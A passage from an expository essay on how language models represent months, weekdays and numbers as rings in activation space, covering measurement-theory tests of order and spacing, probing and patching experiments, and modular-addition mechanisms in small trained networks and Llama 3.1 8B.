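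The distances must grow with separation as well as pass the collapse test. A layer with one neuron per month passes that test perfectly because all 66 distances are equal, and the ring on which each one-month step covers five places also passes perfectly.

Many studies use a looser test, which ranks the distances and the separations and computes the correlation between the two rankings. David and Fomin do this for the days of the week and report 0.87 for Gemma-31B under the scrambled order. They note that agreement in ranks does not establish the shape. Squaring every distance would leave the score unchanged, and seven days spaced evenly along a straight line, with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, still score 0.62 against a ring with ordinary distances. They therefore also use other measures, including a test for a closed loop.

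Passing even the strict test does not show that the network calculates with months. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry is enough to shape the arrangement of months in simple word-embedding models, which give each word a fixed position based on the words around it.

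For counts on a line, the test can compare differences directly. Suppes and Zinnes write abDcd when the difference from a to b is no greater than the difference from c to d. One of their axioms allows swapping the middle terms, so that abDcd implies acDbd. This holds for numbers because b − a ≤ d − c can be rearranged as c − a ≤ d − b. Together with transitivity, the axiom implies that adjoining gaps add consistently. If each of two adjoining gaps is no greater than its counterpart in another adjoining pair, their sum is no greater than the other pair's sum. To see this, suppose abDa′b′ and bcDb′c′. Swapping the middle terms gives aa′Dbb′ and bb′Dcc′, so transitivity gives aa′Dcc′, and swapping again gives acDa′c′.

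Activations can fail the condition that two larger consecutive gaps must add up to a larger total distance. For example, if the states for 1, 2 and 3 form a right-angled corner with sides of length 1, and those for 5, 6 and 7 lie on a straight line with gaps of 0.9, each gap at the corner is larger, but the distance from 1 to 3 is 1.41 and the distance from 5 to 7 is 1.8. Straight-line distances on a bent curve do not behave like differences. Measuring along the curve avoids this failure, but the condition then no longer tests anything, because lengths along a curve add up by definition. On a loop, such as the months of the year, the condition holds only for short steps. Two steps of five months end only two months from the start, while two steps of three months end six months away.

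These conditions are enough for an interval scale when neighbouring values are equally spaced, but not when the spacing is uneven. Dana Scott and Suppes proved that no simple finite list of axioms picks out every finite set of difference comparisons that numbers can represent. So when the spacing is uneven, a researcher has to check whether any numbers satisfy all the comparisons at once. Even when some do, they may not be unique. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies how many equalities between gaps it takes to fix the gaps' relative sizes. For the eleven gaps between twelve ordered counts, it takes at least ten independent equalities.

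Researchers can easily assume equal steps without noticing. In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner measured the distance between two sensations by counting the just noticeable differences between them. As Luce and Suppes point out, he never showed that these differences were equal. A researcher makes the same mistake by assuming that successive counts are one unit apart in activation space because the numbers differ by one.

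Comparing differences as the network treats them requires evidence from the network's behavior. *Axiomatization of Utility* solves the equivalent problem for preferences by offering trades. A housewife has a toaster and a waxer, and may swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which swap is the bigger improvement for her. For a ring of months, one can rotate the state by the same angle from each starting month and record how far the answer moves. If 20 degrees changes January's answer to February but July needs 45 degrees to reach August, the later layers read the ring unevenly, however regular it looks. If the same angle moves the answer by one month from every starting month, the network treats equal angles as equal steps, though it may never add months itself.

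### Do step operators carry out addition?

Write h(m) for the activation for month m, T for the operator that advances it by one month, and Tₖ for the operator that advances it by k months. Addition requires that

- T h(m) = h(m + 1) for every month m,
- TⱼTₖ = Tⱼ₊ₖ,
- T¹² leaves every month where it was.

The first condition requires the same operator to work for every starting value, because a separate rule for each month would be a lookup table. The second requires operators to compose, so that advancing by two months and then by three is the same as advancing by five. The third requires that advancing by twelve months lead back to the starting month.

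If the first condition held exactly, repeating T would give all the longer steps, and the twelfth would return to the start. In practice it holds only approximately, and the other two conditions show how the errors build up. A rotation of 31 degrees instead of 30 overshoots by 12 degrees after twelve steps, which is almost half a month. An operator that shrinks the ring by 5% at each step leaves it at 54% of its original size after twelve steps. Passing the closing condition is not enough by itself, because an operator that does nothing also passes, and so does a rotation by any multiple of 30 degrees.

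As with rods, grouping never matters for operators, because applying one map after another is associative. But order can matter, since matrices fitted separately for two and three months may give different results depending on which is applied first.

The intervention applies T to January's activation and lets the network continue. The network should then answer as it does for February, whether asked for the month's name, its season or its number of days. As with the alphabetical matrix, success would not show that the network applies such an operator itself. Testing that requires changing the amount to be added. David and Fomin did this by overwriting the activation for the number of steps in questions such as "What is 3 steps after Monday?". Among questions that Gemma-31B got right for both the original and new numbers, the answer always changed to match the new number.

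Under the scrambled order, however, Gemma-31B averaged only 57% on questions of one to six steps when it had to answer immediately, even though it always named the next day correctly. It got all of the questions right when told to write out the steps. So a good ring and a reliable single step don't guarantee that the network can compose steps internally.

### Do states between the named values exist?

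Suppes and Zinnes give two sets of axioms for differences. The first requires a midpoint between any two items, and therefore infinitely many items. The second applies to a finite set with equal gaps. Twelve month names can satisfy only the second set, even though the calendar has dates between the first of March and the first of April. Researchers have to test whether activations support more than twelve values.

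Researchers can test for in-between states by giving the network in-between inputs, such as "16 March" or "half past two", and checking whether the activations fall on the curve predicted from other values. A smooth curve can be drawn through any twelve points, so drawing one is not evidence that those states exist. If no input produces states along an arc of the curve, the network may never use that part of the space.

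Steering can place an activation between those for March and April, but the result is easy to misread. The layers of a language model are continuous functions, so moving an activation gradually from March to April must also shift the output probabilities gradually, at least over a short stretch. An even split between "March" and "April" could therefore reflect only uncertainty between the two months. The test is stronger when the midpoint corresponds to a distinct answer. An activation halfway between those for 2 and 4 should yield 3, and one halfway between those for 1 March and 15 March should yield 8 March.

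Suppes and Zinnes describe a further check that psychologists seldom made. If b is the midpoint of a and c, c the midpoint of b and d, and d the midpoint of c and e, then c must also be the midpoint of a and e. Points on a straight line in activation space meet this condition automatically, but it becomes a real test when we determine the midpoints from the network's answers.

### Noise

No real set of 66 distances has exactly six distinct values. Read strictly, the axioms are false of every trained network. Hand observes that when theory and data don't match, the theory may be inadequate or the measurements may contain error, and that usually both are true.

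The simplest repair is to add a threshold. In 1956 Luce introduced *semiorders*, in which one item counts as greater than another only if it exceeds the other by more than a fixed amount δ, and otherwise the two are indistinguishable. For activations, one could set δ from how much the gap between two items varies from sentence to sentence, and stop treating smaller differences as violations.

Another response is to predict held-out values, such as August's place on a ring fitted to the other months. The fit must not include any sentences about August, or their activations will already have influenced the ring.

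Permutation tests estimate how often a pattern this strong would arise if the labels were unrelated to the activations. The usual version for distances is the Mantel test, which shuffles the month labels, recomputes the agreement between distances and calendar separations, and repeats this thousands of times. Each month contributes to eleven of the 66 distances, so one misplaced month affects eleven at once. Ordinary significance tests would treat the distances as independent, so *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) uses Mantel-style permutations instead.

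Seven items, such as the days of the week, have only 360 distinct tours, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/360, or 0.0028, even for a perfect ring. A researcher who tests 60 layers and divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 60 needs a p-value below 0.0008, which no weekday ring can reach. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), which compares five rival distance rules for numbers, uses 10,000 permutations per layer and a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. Under that correction, a weekday ring could pass in a test of 60 layers if at least four layers reached the minimum p-value.

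A line and a ring can both fit the activations better than they fit data with shuffled labels, so rejecting chance doesn't show which shape is right. The shuffle should destroy only the structure being tested. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles labels to test whether a category can be decoded. To test whether differences between conditions point in parallel directions, it scrambles the coordinates separately within each condition, which preserves each condition's internal pattern but removes its alignment with the others.

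Order-constrained statistical models replace an exact axiom with inequalities between probabilities. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018), in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*, start with the hypothesis that patients overdose less often when they have to take tablets more times a day. If θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the probabilities of overdosing with one, two and three daily doses, the hypothesis is that θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃. Observed frequencies can violate this order by chance even if the hypothesis is true.

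For activations, θ₁ could be the probability that, in a randomly chosen sentence, the gap between the states for 1 and 2 exceeds the gap between those for 8 and 9. θ₂ and θ₃ could be the corresponding probabilities for the gaps between 2 and 3 and between 4 and 5, each also compared with the gap between 8 and 9. If spacing tightens as numbers grow, the three probabilities should be in descending order. If all values are equally likely before the data are seen, the chance of that order is one in six. If the data raise that chance to 96%, they favour the ordered model over an unconstrained one by 0.96 divided by 1/6, or about 5.8 to 1. With three probabilities, this ratio cannot exceed 6.

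Heck and Davis-Stober distinguish two sources of disorder. Errors may obscure a single true pattern, or the pattern itself may vary from occasion to occasion. Both are plausible for a network whose activations depend on the prompt. Testing for equal steps with these models requires a stated tolerance, for example that no step is more than 1.2 times as long as another, because exact equality has zero probability under a continuous prior.

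### Comparing rival shapes

A ring can fit well and a line can fit better, so the strongest observational tests compare several shapes on the same activations. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a method for this. The researcher picks a shape by giving a formula for the ideal distance between any two values. For dates on a circle this is the straight-line distance across it. The method lays out points with those distances, then fits a linear map from the activations to the points. Finally it applies the map to activations left out of the fit and computes the *stress*

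S = Σ(mapped distance − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)².

Low stress means a good fit, but Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. They compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equidistant clusters. The activations came from language models of 2 to 70 billion parameters answering questions about three people, such as who was born first.

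A circle fit dates best, a logarithmic line fit durations and frequencies, and a semicircle fit events of the twentieth century. But clusters fit dates best when the question was only who did something in spring. The best-fitting shape therefore depended on the task as well as on the dates in the prompt.

The margins were often small. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the two circles scored 2.27 and 2.21, the semicircle 2.15, the line 1.85 and the clusters 0.46. When Tiblias and colleagues split the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn, the top-scoring shape on most tasks was not clearly better than the shapes ranked second to fourth. They then resampled the data 500 times, which broke almost all the ties. But the resamples reuse the same sentences, so they are not independent experiments, and simply resampling more can make the significance tests look stronger.

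A shape can also score highest without fitting well. A circle scored highest for times of day, at 1.21 in Llama-3.2-3B at the end of the prompt. With shuffled labels it still scored 0.99, probably because randomly scattered points have distances of roughly the right average size. For dates, the drop in the same comparison was much larger, from 1.93 to 0.99. When the labels had only two values, warm and cold months, six of the seven shapes tied exactly, because two points can't be in the wrong order.

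The deeper limitation is that the fitting step is a linear probe. Tiblias and colleagues held out randomly chosen activations, not whole dates or months, so the data used for fitting had usually included other sentences with nearby dates. If the layer with one neuron per month were noiseless and held no information about the day, a linear map could still put each month in the middle of its span on any of these shapes, because it can send the layer's twelve states to any points. By the stress formula, a circle would score about 4.5 and a line about 5.0, both far above the real scores for dates, though the layer contains neither shape. A high score alone is therefore not evidence of even spacing. The circle's lead over the line in the real models is more informative, because the line would score higher in this imaginary layer.

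Tiblias and colleagues also intervened by adding noise to the date's activation at the first layer. Noise confined to the subspace their method had found lowered accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. So the network depends on the subspace, but noise there would do the same damage to unordered clusters as to a ring. Good shapes also appeared in models that answered no better than chance.

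## The circle of months and weekdays: order and spacing

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the rings of months and weekdays in two real language models: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters. Many researchers assumed at the time that a network represents every concept as a single direction in activation space. Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that need two or more directions.

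### How the search worked

They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of fixed directions from a long list. Training penalises it for every direction it uses, so only a few are active at a time. Two directions would be enough to span the plane of a ring, but then almost every point on the ring would need both. The penalty is lower if the network learns many directions spread around the ring, each covering a short arc. A ring should therefore show up as a group of directions, each pointing roughly the same way as its neighbours.

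Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 such directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, and 65,536 from layer 8 of Mistral 7B into about 2,700. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's directions alone and plotted them along their *principal components*, the directions in which the points vary most. They inspected roughly 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by eye. In both models, one cluster had the days of the week in order around a ring, and another had the months. GPT-2 also had a curve for the years of the twentieth century. The rings usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the cluster was active, so the full shape is more like a cone.

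The autoencoder had no access to the calendar, so the days and months could easily have appeared out of order. Engels and colleagues scored up to four planes for each GPT-2 cluster. If the points were placed at random, the chance of finding calendar order in one of four planes would be about 1 in 90 for the seven days and about 1 in five million for the twelve months.

Engels and colleagues also wanted to exclude pairs of one-dimensional quantities that merely share a plane. They call a two-dimensional feature *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its axes so that either the two coordinates are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or the points split into separate groups, one of which lies along a line. Otherwise, the feature is *irreducible*. A code with one direction for each breed of dog is reducible in the second way, and so is the layer with one neuron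 per month.

Real activations never meet such a definition exactly, so the paper used two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and it should be high. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around any line, and it should be low. The three calendar clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among the 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 when the two scores were combined.

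But both irreducibility scores depend only on where the points lie. Shuffling the names of the days would not change them, so they don't measure order.

### Changing the angle

To find out whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Pairing seven days with seven durations gave 49 prompts, and pairing twelve months with twelve durations gave 144.

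| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both rings but does no better than guessing. Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were exactly one month early, which would be unlikely if the model treated the months as unordered labels. But it would make the same mistake if it counted January itself as the first month, whether or not it had a ring. Llama 3 8B's weekday errors show no such pattern. Of the 20, 18 were "Tuesday" or "Thursday".

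The next step was a *circular probe*. Number the months α = 0 to 11 and give each its place on an evenly spaced circle,

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/12), sin(2πα/12)),

or the same with 7 in place of 12 for days. If x is the activation at the word for the month and W reduces it to its first five principal components, the probe is the matrix P that minimises

Σ ‖P W x − circle(α)‖²

over all the prompts. The even spacing here comes from the target. For each of the two output coordinates, P has five adjustable numbers, with which it has to match seven days or twelve months. That is enough freedom to push seven randomly scattered days most of the way onto an even ring, but not twelve months.

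Engels and colleagues then used the probe to patch activations. They moved the activation's position in the plane of the ring to the point for a different day or month and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, so only the two coordinates in the plane carried information about the day or month to the later layers. They calculated the new position from the formula for the circle instead of taking it from a run on another prompt. They did this 294 times for days and 1,584 times for months, and compared the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer for the new day or month. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the point on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

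They repeated the test on Mistral's weekdays using the autoencoder's plane, which clustering had found without day labels. At layer 8, the new answer outscored the old one by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 using the fitted probe. At layer 6, where neither the plane nor the probe had been fitted, the new answer still led by 2.32 with the autoencoder's plane, while the layer 8 probe had no effect. This version is better evidence than the first because, within a fixed plane, the probe has only four numbers to place seven days.

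In a final experiment on Mistral's weekdays, they moved the point over a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, and recorded the model's top answer at each position. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. The result shows that the later layers distinguish the days by their position around the ring, so turning the point forward runs through the days in order. It doesn't show that the layers treat equal angles as equal steps. If each day has a sector of about 51 degrees, a patched point can be 25 degrees from the day's true position and still land in the right sector. Measuring the width of each sector would show whether the steps are equal.

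### From order to distance

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) comes closest in this literature to a theory of scale types. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates of the year, for example, the distance can be the number of days between them, going the shorter way round. The first of the paper's two assumptions is that values and activations correspond one to one and continuously. The activations therefore form a curve with the same connections as the values, which is a loop for dates and an open curve for years. In the terms of measurement theory, the correspondence preserves cyclic order for dates but allows any amount of stretching.

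The second assumption concerns spacing. Give every activation length one, and measure the similarity of two activations by the cosine of the angle between them. Modell and colleagues assume that, for nearby values, this similarity is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. Any activation has similarity 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1. The squared straight-line distance between two activations of length one is 2 minus twice their similarity, which for nearby values is approximately

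2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d².

A short step on the calendar therefore becomes a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in activation space. Adding up short steps gives their theorem that lengths along the curve equal lengths on the calendar, up to a choice of unit. Such a distance-preserving map is an *isometry*.

This is easier to prove than it may seem, because the same function g has to hold everywhere. If we require 1 and 2 January to be exactly as similar as 1 and 2 July, we have already assumed equal spacing for short steps, and the theorem extends it to long ones. So the evidence for equal spacing has to come from data.

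Modell and colleagues propose two tests. The first is to plot similarity against squared distance and see whether similarity falls as distance grows. The second is to estimate distances along the curve by adding up steps between neighbouring points, then check whether they are proportional to calendar distances. They applied both tests to dates written in the form "1st January", using an OpenAI model that turns text into a single vector, mainly for search. After they reduced the vectors to a few principal components, distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distances.

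A high correlation can occur even when the spacing is uneven. Suppose the length of a day's step varied smoothly over the year, from 23% below the average to 23% above it. The longest steps would be 1.6 times the shortest, but the correlation would still be about 0.97. The method can also go wrong when noise brings two distant parts of the curve close together and creates a short cut between them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) has since proposed a supervised probe as another way to find such curves. Still, the test can give a negative result. For GPT-2's representations of years, it rejected even spacing although the order was almost perfect.

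*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. Even spacing would give 51.4 degrees.

Even spacing could mean an equal angle for each month or an equal angle for each day, but the two rings are nearly the same. If each day gets an equal angle and each month sits at its midpoint, March is 58.2 degrees from January instead of 60, because February is short. No month's position differs by more than 2 degrees between the rings. A measurement that allows steps to vary by a fifth can't distinguish them.

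### Why text produces rings

The proof by Karkada and colleagues about word embeddings suggests why a network trained to predict words should place months on a ring at all. If P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities, the embedding is built from a table whose entries are close to

log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))].

An entry in the table is positive if two words occur together more often than chance. The embedding keeps the strongest patterns in the table, which are its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list of weights, one for each word, and multiplying it by the table only rescales it.

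Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how many steps apart they are, and write it C(s) for months s steps apart. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and mathematicians call such a table *circulant*. Give month m the weight cos(30°m) and multiply by the table. The result for month m is

Σ C(s) cos(30°(m + s)) = cos(30°m) × Σ C(s) cos(30°s),

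where the sum runs over all twelve separations. The sine terms cancel because C is the same forwards and backwards. So the table returns the same wave, multiplied by a constant. The same is true of sin(30°m), with the same constant. An embedding that keeps this pair gives each month the coordinates cos(30°m) and sin(30°m), up to a common scale, and these are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle.

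Waves with two, three or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors. The pair with five cycles a year places consecutive months 150 degrees apart, which gives a ring with equal steps but the wrong order. The symmetry therefore explains the spacing but not the order. The order arises because the association between months weakens steadily with separation, which makes the constant for one cycle a year the largest. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline fits the association between months in English Wikipedia well.

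The faster waves are weaker but do not vanish. The wave with two cycles a year bends the circle up and down into a saddle shape. Modell and colleagues had noticed such bending when they plotted Mistral's months and weekdays in three dimensions instead of two.

The word "May" fits badly because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they compute the plane of the ring from word embeddings. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, May is out of place in every layer when the prompt is just the month's name. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer.

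In their most informative experiment, they removed the direct evidence by overwriting every month-to-month entry in the table with the value expected if months occurred near each other only by chance. This has much the same effect as deleting all sentences that mention two months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a ring in the right order, and even the similarities between months were close to the original ones.

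The ring survives because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Only 144 of the 625 million entries were overwritten, while the yearly pattern is present across all the seasonal words, so an embedding that keeps only the strongest patterns still recovers it. When Karkada and colleagues reduced the vocabulary to the twelve months and ten seasonal words, the months still formed a ring. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order.

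Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each short block of Wikipedia text. The principal components of the twelve month columns already form a ring before any network is trained. They then trained an autoencoder to compress these records into 1,000 dimensions, and its directions for the months also formed a ring. Sharing directions is useful when there are fewer dimensions than words. For example, the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

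A ring can be partly a side effect of compression. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations were cyclic, the autoencoder formed a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, as in the layer with one neuron per month.

### Does an inherited ring encode the time of year?

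A sceptic would answer that the ring encodes facts about words. Williams warned that a network's states can mirror one structure only because that structure resembles another, and here we know that the other structure is how people use the words. The displaced "May" supports this answer, since its position in the embeddings depends on how people use the word and not on when the month falls. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes a similar case about places and dates. Simple word embeddings explained 50 to 59% of the variance in places' coordinates, against 88 to 91% for Llama 2, a larger network. Barenholtz concludes that decoding a property can't by itself distinguish a representation of that property from word associations. The study doesn't test months or cover experiments that change activations.

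The other answer is that the text has this pattern because the year does. People in the northern hemisphere write about skiing in December because that is when there is snow. The overwriting experiment supports this, since the ring remains even without direct information about which months appear together. It remains because hundreds of words are affected by a common cause, the time of year. Learning the pattern from text is no objection either, since most people learned the order of the months by hearing the names recited, and nobody concludes that they know only about names.

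Prieto and colleagues distinguish *presence-coding* features from *value-coding* ones. A presence-coding feature only signals that something is there, such as the word "March", and any ring among such features comes from correlations in the data. A value-coding feature can be read as a number, such as an angle, and a network may form it because a task needs it. They trained a small network on addition that wraps around, using inputs with no correlations to copy. A ring formed anyway, and removing it cut accuracy from 100% to 3%. The months in their autoencoder are presence-coding. But a language model could learn a ring from correlations in text and later use it as a value, so knowing how a ring formed isn't enough to tell what it encodes.

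If encoding requires only that the relations match and have the right cause, the months qualify, and the overwriting experiment is good evidence for this. If encoding also requires the network to use those relations, the answer depends on the model. GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the sums. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B read the day or month from the angle, but they could then look up the answer in memory. Gupta and colleagues also cite work in which a model has a ring for a cyclic concept but calculates without it.

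Of these studies, only Modell and colleagues distinguish matching order from matching distance, so most of the conclusions about scale come from applying measurement theory to the results. The geometry supports cyclic order for both days and months. For months and dates, it comes close to supporting a cyclic interval scale. There is a good explanation of why the steps should be equal, but only loose measurements of whether they are. The interventions also support cyclic order, but they don't show whether the steps are equal.

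## Adding on a circle: small trained networks and calendar sums in Llama

A language model that arranges the months in a ring could add two months to November by turning through 60 degrees. Some small networks that researchers train only on *modular addition* do add in roughly this way. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Weekday sums are addition modulo 7, and month sums are modulo 12.

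Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network used in today's language models, on addition modulo 113. Its training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. The network had never seen the other pairs, so it must have learned something about addition itself.

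### Several circles at once

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places every number on several circles at the same time. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, so adding 1 moves a number k places forward out of p. To add a and b, the network combines their angles using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine. This gives the point at angle 2πk(a + b)/p. Taking the remainder needs no extra step, because a point that passes the top of the circle simply carries on round. Each possible answer c then gets the score

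cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c is the right answer, and the network adds up the scores from its different circles.

The network they studied in most detail relied on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

Five circles work better than one because they widen the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong answer. On a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. If the five circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are 16 too high or too low, score about 2.6.

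The same cosines determine the distances between the numbers. When all five circles are combined, numbers that differ by 16 are closest together, and consecutive numbers are farther apart than about 90% of other pairs. The network adds almost perfectly even though 1 is not next to 0 on any of its circles.

### Seven numbers on one circle

A smaller example, with p = 7 and k = 3, shows how this is possible. Each number a goes to place 3a mod 7.

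| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the circle | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The numbers are arranged around the circle in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, so that, counting places from 0, the number a sits at place 3a modulo 7. Adding the places of 5 and 4, which are 1 and 5, gives place 6. The number there is 2, which is the remainder when 5 + 4 = 9 is divided by 7. This works for every pair because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b). The arrangement therefore preserves all sums modulo 7, even though the neighbours of 0 are 5 and 2 instead of 1 and 6.

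The steps on this circle are equal but the order is wrong, as on the ring where each one-month step covers five places. So it also passes every test for a step operator, which here is a rotation of about 154 degrees.

This could not happen with rods, because their sums determine their order. One rod is longer than another if it matches the other plus some third rod. That test fails modulo 7, because you can get from any number to any other by adding. For example, 1 + 4 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 1. The sums therefore fit every value of k from 1 to 6 equally well. If we ignore direction, these six values give three orders around the circle, one of which is counting order.

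Only three of the 360 possible orders preserve sums, but an arrangement can preserve sums without preserving neighbours, and vice versa. A ring with the weekdays in calendar order but unevenly spaced preserves neighbours and does not preserve sums, while the circle above preserves sums even though it separates neighbouring days.

The training task doesn't favor counting order either. The network receives the numbers as unrelated labels, and renaming every number a as 3a would leave the table of sums unchanged. Chance seems to determine the order instead. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved for a simple two-layer network that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The winner is the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned in the neuron's random initial weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects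 that such analyses begin by describing the weights as waves, and tries to derive the waves from the training data.

Since the order is arbitrary, the numbers can be relabelled to undo it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) does this so that every circle has frequency 1. For the circle above, this means counting in fives. After relabelling, neurons from quite different networks look much the same.

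They also trained networks on values of p that are not prime, where a single circle can lose information. With k = 3, the twelve months share four places, three to each, so the circle preserves sums modulo 4 but puts January and May in the same place. A circle with k = 4 preserves sums modulo 3, and the two circles together identify the month. This is an instance of the Chinese remainder theorem. McCracken and colleagues argue that trained networks use an approximate version of it, in which the number of circles grows only as the logarithm of p.

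The useful order of numbers around the circle depends on the operation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. If the numbers sit around a circle in that order, with 1 at place 0, then 2 is at place 2 and 6 is at place 3. Adding those places gives place 5, where the number 5 sits. This is correct because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

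### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues' method is known as the *clock* because it adds angles as a clock hand does. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described another method, the *pizza*, in networks trained on addition modulo 59. A pizza network first takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

An ordinary clock face shows why this helps. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, which is half of their sum. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 9, opposite 3. So the midpoints for all pairs with the sum 6 lie on one line through the centre, and the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. Taking a midpoint needs no multiplication, unlike the clock method, which multiplies sines and cosines.

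The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9, although their sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the method is still unreliable for pairs that are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

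Later work has mostly removed this contrast. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks and a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. They looked at the inputs to the first hidden layer, where a clock should already have the point at the summed angle, and instead found the same filled disc of midpoints in both kinds of network. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, doesn't arise naturally in practice. This is compatible with the measurements of Nanda and colleagues, who found the summed angles one step later, in the hidden layer's output.

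Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy met the paper's strict criterion for having circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, and the paper does not settle how those networks add.

### Six months after August

Llama 3.1 8B has rings for months and weekdays that follow the calendar, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it doesn't add on them as the small networks do. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

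They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with amounts of up to two full cycles, and also gave it ordinary sums of two numbers up to 100. It got 97% of the ordinary sums right.

| Task | Correct when the amount is at most one cycle | Correct when the answer comes before the end of the cycle | Correct when it passes the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
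| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns cover amounts of up to two cycles. On a ring, going four months on from November is the same turn as going four months on from January, so passing December should make no difference. The drop in accuracy for sums that pass the end of the cycle suggests that the calculation has a beginning and an end. But these sums also tend to involve larger amounts, which could explain the drop, so accuracy alone can't show whether the calculation is circular.

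Feucht and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* to find out where the calculation happens. This method searches for a small subspace of the activations that holds one input to the problem, such as the starting month. Suppose the model is answering "two months after April", and the researchers replace the part of its activation in that subspace with the corresponding part from "six months after October". If the subspace holds only the starting month, the answer should become December, two months after October. The researchers adjust the subspace to make such swaps work as often as possible, then test it on pairs of questions not used in the fitting.

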